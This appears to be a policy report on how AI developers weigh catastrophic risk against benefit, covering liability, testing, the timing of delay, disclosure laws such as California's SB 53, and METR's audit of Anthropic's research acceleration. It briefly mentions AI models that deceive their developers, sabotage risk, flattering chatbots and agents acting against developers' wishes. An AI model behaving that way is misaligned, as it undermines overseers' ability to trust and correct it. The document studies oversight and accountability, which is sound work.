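A developer would calculate the value of a delay differently, because it can't lose more than it owns. A company worth $1 trillion could pay at most a fourteenth of the value the federal government assigns to a million lives. So even if courts always held it liable, it would spend $10 billion on a delay only if the delay cut the risk by at least one percentage point.

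The economists João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles study this problem in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In their model, nobody knows in advance how much an algorithm will harm people other than its users, but a developer can learn more by testing it on a limited scale before full release. They find that neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing alone produces the best outcome for society. If testing is cheap, mandatory testing combined with liability comes close, even when the developer's liability is limited.

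A simplified example shows why. Suppose a model will earn its developer $10 billion and has a 5% chance of causing $100 billion of harm to others. A trial costs $1 billion and would reveal the harm in time to cancel the release. Testing first is better for society, with an expected net benefit of $8.5 billion, compared with $5 billion from releasing the model untested. The table shows what the developer would earn.

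| Rule | Expected profit, released untested | Expected profit, tested first |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | $10 billion | $8.5 billion |
| Full liability | $5 billion | $8.5 billion |
| Liability capped at $20 billion | $9 billion | $8.5 billion |
| $5 billion tax on untested releases | $5 billion | $8.5 billion |

The developer skips the trial if it faces no liability or if its liability is capped at $20 billion. The tax changes its decision because the developer pays the tax before any disaster, when it still has the money. Full liability has the same effect only if the developer could pay $100 billion.

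Mandatory testing without liability also fails, because a developer that learned its model was harmful would still earn $10 billion by releasing it. If it faced even $20 billion in damages, it would cancel the release, so the two rules work better together. However, the table assumes that a trial always reveals the problem. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview could reveal software flaws, but Amazon and Apple were unlikely to show Anthropic how criminals would use the model. A limited trial is also unlikely to reveal a disaster that would happen once in ten thousand releases.

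### Extreme stakes

The disagreement becomes sharper when the possible disaster is human extinction and the possible benefits include much higher incomes and longer lives. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, examines that trade in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest example, AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% annual chance of extinction. Society chooses how long to use it before stopping and keeping the gains. It should stop when:

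Value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption = growth rate ÷ annual extinction risk

With these numbers, the right-hand side is 10. A year of life is initially worth about six times a year's consumption, and the ratio rises as people get richer because they have more to lose and need extra income less.

In Jones's model, how long society should use AI depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, society should use AI for 40 years, which would raise incomes about 55-fold and carry about a 33% chance of extinction. If each doubling adds half as much as the one before, society should stop after about four and a half years, with incomes 57% higher and a 4% chance of extinction. Jones also finds that people would accept much larger risks if AI reduced deaths from disease, because they would then gain extra years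 of life as well as higher incomes.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) estimates the best level of spending on AI safety. If a statistical life is valued at $10 million, a person would pay $100,000 to remove a 1% risk of death, which is more than annual US GDP per person. In most of the paper's scenarios, the best level of spending exceeds 1% of GDP a year. For the United States, that would be roughly $300 billion, or 30 delays at the hypothetical price of $10 billion each. The value of a statistical life is hard to apply to a risk as large as 1%, but the conclusion would hold even if that value were much lower.

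In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom focuses on the lives lost to delay. He considers only people alive today and supposes that advanced AI could defeat ageing. If people have 40 years left without advanced AI and would live about 1,400 years with it, developing it increases their expected lifespan as long as the chance that AI kills everyone is below about 97% (1 − 40/1,400). He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

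A delay can still be justified. About 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population each year. Even if AI would have saved all of them, waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points. Bostrom's models often favour moving quickly until the technology exists, then pausing briefly before full deployment. Such a pause resembles Anthropic's restriction of a finished model more than its decision to postpone training.

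The small effect of the November delay also limits how many deaths it could cause. About 7 million people die in six weeks, but only 340,000 to 510,000 die in two to three days. If the delay postponed life-saving AI by two to three days, it would have to lower the chance of extinction by between 1 in 24,000 and 1 in 16,000 to save more lives than it lost, in expectation.

Bostrom's 97% depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If AI only doubled the remaining 40 years, the acceptable risk would fall to 50%. His calculation also leaves out people not yet born, who would lose their entire lives in an extinction and gain little from earlier cures for people alive today. Including them would favour much more caution.

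The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) objects to imposing a risk of extinction on people without their consent. A patient can refuse a dangerous operation, but an AI developer that accepts this risk decides for eight billion people, including those who would refuse it however low the odds.

A rule against imposing any risk without consent would ban driving, and people who die waiting for a cure have not consented to the delay either. But the objection about consent is much stronger when the risk is extinction. Drivers endanger each other roughly equally, under laws they can vote to change, and a crash leaves other people alive to change those laws. Jones and Bostrom both calculate what would be good for people on average, so finding the policy with the highest expected benefit does not answer the objection. A developer that passed their tests would still be choosing for people who had not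 authorized it to.

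## Should developers publish their thresholds and trade-offs?

People can't accept or object to a risk they haven't been told about. Frontier developers publish the thresholds at which they promise to act. They publish far less about how much harm they expect after a release, how they weigh it against a model's benefits, or which staff disagreed. The table lists what a developer could disclose and what current rules call for.

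| What could be disclosed | Example from another case | California and New York | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The FAA's limit of three expected deaths | Public, in the developer's own terms | Filed with the regulator |
| Residual risk at release | Two expected deaths before the MCAS repair | Public summary of the risk assessment and its results | Filed, with reasons for accepting the risk |
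| Fix window | Seven months for MCAS | Serious incidents reported to the state, with no repair date | Serious incidents and the company's response, reported to the regulator |
| Exchange rate between harm and benefit | Ford's $200,000 per death | Nothing | Nothing |
| Who decided, and over whose objection | The warnings about HH inside OpenAI | Public description of internal governance | Filed account of how the company decided |

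### What the rules require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places the most requirements on companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must publish a framework describing how it sets its thresholds, applies safeguards and reviews them before deploying a model. With each new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. If it materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change. A change like Anthropic's new threshold for novel weapons would need such a justification.

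The company decides how specific to be, so it could describe its threshold as "significant help" to weapon-makers, report that it found the risk acceptable, and comply without giving any numbers.

California's officials receive more information than the public does. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request. A developer may also redact the documents it publishes where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

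A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The definition of a critical safety incident covers stolen models and loss of control that lead to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The suicides in the GPT-4o lawsuits do not seem to qualify. The law also does not require a developer to say when it will fix the fault.

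Companies don't have to record who objected to a release. But if staff responsible for assessing or managing critical incidents report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, companies can't legally punish them for it. This protection probably wouldn't have helped the OpenAI employees who thought HH was too flattering.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only California's attorney general can seek it. The maximum is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company the main duties cover, and about 7% of the value federal agencies assign to one statistical life. A large developer that wanted to keep something secret could easily afford the fine, though it might worry about the publicity.

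New York's final RAISE Act, signed on 27 March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the act requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law. But New York is creating an office within its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, so its requirements could become more specific. Davis Polk adds that both this office and the state's attorney general will be able to enforce parts of the act.

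The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) comes closest to requiring a statement of residual risk. The code is voluntary, but signing it can help developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign the safety chapter must set risk tiers and decide how to judge whether a risk is acceptable. Before putting a model on the market, they must send the European Commission's AI Office a report justifying the remaining risk, including the safety margin. They need to publish only a summary, with the sensitive parts removed, and only where publishing it would help to assess or reduce the risk.

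Securities law is meant to protect investors, who can sue a company that misleads them about risks to the value of its shares. Anthropic announced in its amended S-1, filed before it went public in November 2026, that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, "based on what we expect from future models". Investors needed to know that, but a securities filing covers harm to other people only to the extent that it could also hurt the company, for example through lawsuits or lost customers.

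Three main proposals to regulate frontier AI were before the US Congress in early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model, and the draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. These two measures would give information to officials more directly than to the public. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

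### The case for publishing

If a developer publishes its figures, outsiders can check whether its decisions are consistent. Suppose it reports that it bought a safeguard costing $4 million per expected death averted and rejected one costing $15 million. Any price per death between those figures would explain both choices. If it then declines a repair costing $2 million per expected death averted, readers can ask what changed without first settling what a life is worth. OpenAI gave outsiders no such figures when it brought GPT-4o back, so the implied price could have been almost anything.

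People exposed to a risk also have a claim to know about it, particularly if they get nothing in return. Tysabri patients could weigh a known chance of a brain infection against fewer relapses. Parents in Austin had no such choice, but if they had known the number of illegal passes and the date of the next software update, they could have decided whether to meet the bus themselves. The claim covers only information that people can use to protect themselves or to object, so it doesn't give parents a right to Waymo's source code.

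Common minimum standards need comparable figures. Anterola and colleagues argue that when nobody can compare or audit thresholds, a company can justify releasing a model quickly while claiming to meet commitments similar to its competitors'. Stricter companies then come under pressure to match the weakest. A shared minimum, measured the same way by every company, would relieve that pressure and still let any company set a stricter limit.

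In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) suggests a way to get these figures. The US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter wants it to run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. For example, a regulator might describe a cyberattack that shuts a region's hospitals for a week, then ask every developer for the likely cost and the chance that its model would contribute. If one developer answered 1 in 1,000 and another with a similar model answered 1 in a million, the regulator would know which assumptions to question, even if both answers were wrong.

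Ajeya Cotra, who has led outside investigations of AI companies for METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' safety claims are still too vague for anyone to verify, so the priority should be producing and publishing evidence, not just figures. Researchers at one company already read their competitors' reports to learn how to train and monitor models safely, but they usually find too little detail to copy the method. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from moving quickly, could contribute too. Publishing the evidence would also expose lenient evaluators, since readers could see whether a favourable verdict followed from the data.

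### Objections and replies

Companies have reason to fear that a written trade-off will be used against them. In Viscusi's experiments, people eligible for jury service punished companies more when the companies had analysed the risk. A developer that published its price per death would be giving plaintiffs evidence to use in court.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues the opposite, that documentation protects responsible developers. American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, which may be stricter than what is customary. In a 1932 case, a court faulted a tugboat's owner for not carrying a working radio receiver, although most tugs had none, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost. A developer therefore can't rely on the defense that its competitors were equally careless, and may need records to show that its own choice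 was reasonable. The paper also cites interviews with judges, lawyers and insurers in the nuclear industry, which found that thorough governance records can reduce liability and make insurance easier to get.

The two findings are compatible. The nuclear interviews were about evidence that a company manages risk well, whereas Viscusi's respondents reacted to a company that had put a dollar value on deaths and then declined to prevent them. Kierans and colleagues recommend that companies document their risk trade-offs and the reasons for them, which would produce both evidence of risk management and a record of how the company valued harms. A developer's lawyers would probably welcome a record of its testing but try to leave out those valuations.

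Developers may also game published thresholds by aiming just below the limit or choosing a measurement that keeps them there. Secrecy wouldn't remove the temptation, since a developer knows its own threshold either way, and it would make the gaming harder for others to notice. Fixing the method of measurement in advance would help more. Misuse filters are different, because outsiders game them. A scammer who learned that Meta blocked small advertisers at eight fraud flags could stop at seven. A company could give such cut-offs to a regulator and publish only the rates of missed harm and mistaken blocks.

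Another worry is that published figures will seem more precise than they are. Anterola and colleagues' figure of $67.9 billion a year in added cybercrime would look authoritative in a headline, although they chose most of the inputs themselves. A developer can publish a range and the assumptions behind it, as the National Academies recommended for aircraft. If it withholds the figures, as the EPA now does with the value of cleaner air, readers can't tell whether the uncertainty is small or large enough to reverse the decision.

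Antitrust law complicates joint limits because it generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they supply, and a shared promise to delay new models could look like such an agreement. In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. A company that publishes its own limit has not made an agreement with its competitors, though a plaintiff might cite identical limits at several companies as evidence of one. Companies that follow a minimum set by law face much less antitrust risk. Most antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption for AI safety but welcomed guidance from regulators.

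Antitrust concerns are a stronger objection to private coordination than to publishing. Cotra notes that legal and social obstacles make it very hard for companies to share detailed information privately with competitors, so they learn about each other's safety work mainly from what each makes public.

The hardest objection to answer is that disclosure can help attackers or rivals. Publishing a count of expected deaths or a repair date helps them little, but the evidence for a safety claim is sometimes itself a valuable research result. When Claude Mythos Preview's abilities jumped, Anthropic attributed the gains to human researchers, not to AI speeding up its own development. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company's admission that its most direct evidence for this was also the evidence "we are least able to substantiate publicly". Anthropic had given outside reviewers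 more information than it gave the public.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in late 2026 tested how much an outside reviewer can establish when the evidence is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends on whether progress has doubled or will double, for reasons that plausibly include AI. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined that question from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free, which it did mostly to analyse the data.

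METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though multiples near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR. The models' scores on an index of many benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

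*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic was more definite in the public version, where it wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. From the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

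The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure, so the data could not show which side of the line Anthropic was on. Readers of the public report could not have known this. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could have published its own doubt in August, because saying "just below two, and possibly above" would not have revealed how it trains models.

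An audit therefore corrected a misleading impression, but readers could not check the correction. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

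Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, he defended them by saying that the details had commercial value and might help competitors speed up their own work. This is partly a safety argument, because publication could have increased the risk it was meant to reveal if it had sped up a less careful rival. But a company protecting an ordinary trade secret would say the same thing, and outsiders can't tell the two motives apart without seeing the evidence.

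The redactions were unusually heavy. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and examined whether AI agents might act against their developers' wishes. The companies withheld nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what the report noted. The pace of research is much closer to what the companies compete on, so independent evidence about it may be the hardest to publish.

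### What disclosure changed in other industries

The FDA offers a recent precedent for overriding commercial secrecy. When it declines to approve a drug, it sends the company a letter explaining why, and for decades it generally kept these letters confidential. In July 2025 it published more than 200 of them, for drugs it had later approved. That September it released 89 more and promised to publish new letters promptly. It still removes trade secrets and personal information.

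There was good evidence that companies' own accounts were incomplete. In a 2015 study in the *BMJ*, Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA compared 61 of the agency's rejection letters with the companies' announcements. The announcements included only 14% of the separate points in the letters. Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients taking the drug, and only one of the matching announcements mentioned this. Anthropic's two August reports differed far less, but the problem was similar, since readers of the public version could not see how doubtful its main claim was.

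The FDA's policy is too new to show whether it has made companies more candid or drugs safer. It can at least help another company avoid repeating a failed trial design. A rival AI developer could learn from a published mistake in the same way, although it might use the lesson to build a more capable model instead of a safer one.

Mining provides better evidence that disclosure can change conduct. Since 2010, US law has required mine owners that report to the securities regulator to include their safety records in their financial reports. Those records were already on a government website, but Hans Christensen and colleagues found in a 2017 study that also reporting them to investors cut safety citations by 11% and injuries by 13%, compared with mines whose owners had no such duty. Labour productivity fell by about 0.9%. The requirement seems to have changed what owners paid attention to.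 An equivalent rule might require listed AI developers to include overdue safety fixes in their financial reports.

Publication can also lead developers to fix problems sooner. A 2010 study by Ashish Arora and colleagues found that once a software flaw became public, the vendor was about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. But disclosure also tells attackers about the flaw, so some of that speed came from putting users at risk.

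Other results have not held up. An influential 2003 study by Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie credited Los Angeles County's restaurant hygiene grades with a 20% fall in hospital stays for food poisoning. In 2019 Daniel Ho and colleagues re-examined the data, traced the apparent fall to a salmonella outbreak in southern California just before the grades began, and found no sign that grading had reduced illness. Miners' injuries and software patches are fairly easy to count and to link to a company, while food poisoning often isn't. By that standard, disclosure should do more to improve an AI developer's repair times than its effect on users' mental health.

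### Ways to disclose

Full publication would let anyone check whether companies are consistent, and would prevent them from telling regulators one thing and the public another. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes the most extreme form, a proposal by the AI Futures Project. The United States and China would regulate frontier AI jointly, and roughly anything that one AI researcher could see, everyone could see. Companies would have no secrets for rivals to steal. But the plan relies on an agreement to ban whatever looks too dangerous. Without one, publishing everything would give useful methods to criminals and the least careful developer. Publishing only thresholds, estimated ranges of harm and repair dates would avoid most of that danger, but the published material could still be used against companies in front of a jury.

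Filing confidentially with a regulator keeps details from rivals and attackers, and lets an official compare several companies' figures. California has begun doing this with summaries of internal risk. However, a regulator may have the right number and still make the wrong decision. The FAA had its own estimate of deaths from MCAS and let the 737 MAX fly, and nobody outside could challenge its assumption about pilots until after the second crash. A summary also gives the regulator only what the company chose to include. Boeing had recorded the test pilot's slow response, but it had no record of telling the FAA about it.

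Delayed publication suits secrets that lose their value over time. Even if Anthropic's redacted evidence would help rivals in November 2026, much of it may be obsolete once they catch up. California requires developers to keep the unredacted text for five years, so legislators could also require them to release it after a set time, unless it would still help attackers. Security researchers use a shorter delay for software flaws, commonly giving the maker 90 days before they publish. Developers may be more honest if they know the text will be released. But people at risk in the meantime would not see the redacted evidence, and when new models arrive every few months, even a one-year delay could span several generations of models.

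A third-party audit gives the public an independent verdict sooner, and auditors can be blunt. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because its staff survey was too small and too vaguely worded to provide much evidence. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers saw both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so they could tell whether the redactions made Anthropic's case look stronger than it was.

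A reviewer's terms of access affect how far readers can trust its verdict. Anthropic had a chance to edit METR's (2026) published summary of its tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, although METR approved the final text. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Even so, a reviewer who depends on a company for future access may soften a criticism without being asked.

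Auditors are also scarce. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic amounted to about half a year of one person's work. Häggström's *The situation we are in* quotes a warning that METR and similar organisations feel "woefully under-resourced" and struggle even to read all the safety claims that developers make. A law could create demand and steady funding for auditors. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a requirement for an annual independent audit with a published summary, in the act as it stood before the March 2026 amendments.

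Viscusi's proposal addresses companies' fear of juries, which the other designs mostly leave in place. He would give companies legal protection for their product risk analyses, so that a sound analysis could not be used as evidence against the company that wrote it. He would also have companies put a higher value on lives, and have regulators fine them at least the value of a statistical life for each death caused by a defect. At the $9.1 million he used, General Motors would have been fined at least $1.1 billion for 124 deaths, instead of $35 million.

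AI developers could publish their analyses under the kind of legal protection that covers NTSB accident reports. The NTSB makes these reports public, but federal law bars plaintiffs from using the board's conclusions in a suit for damages. The protection would have to cover only the analysis, however, and leave test results and warnings from staff available as evidence. Grimshaw's lawyers needed the crash tests and the price of the $2.35 shield to show what Ford knew.

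Judges would also have to decide which analyses were sound. A company could use the full federal value for each death and still reach the answer it wanted by assuming very few deaths. The FAA's 737 MAX analysis followed the agency's own method, and a judge reading it in January 2019 would probably have had no reason to question the assumption that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly.
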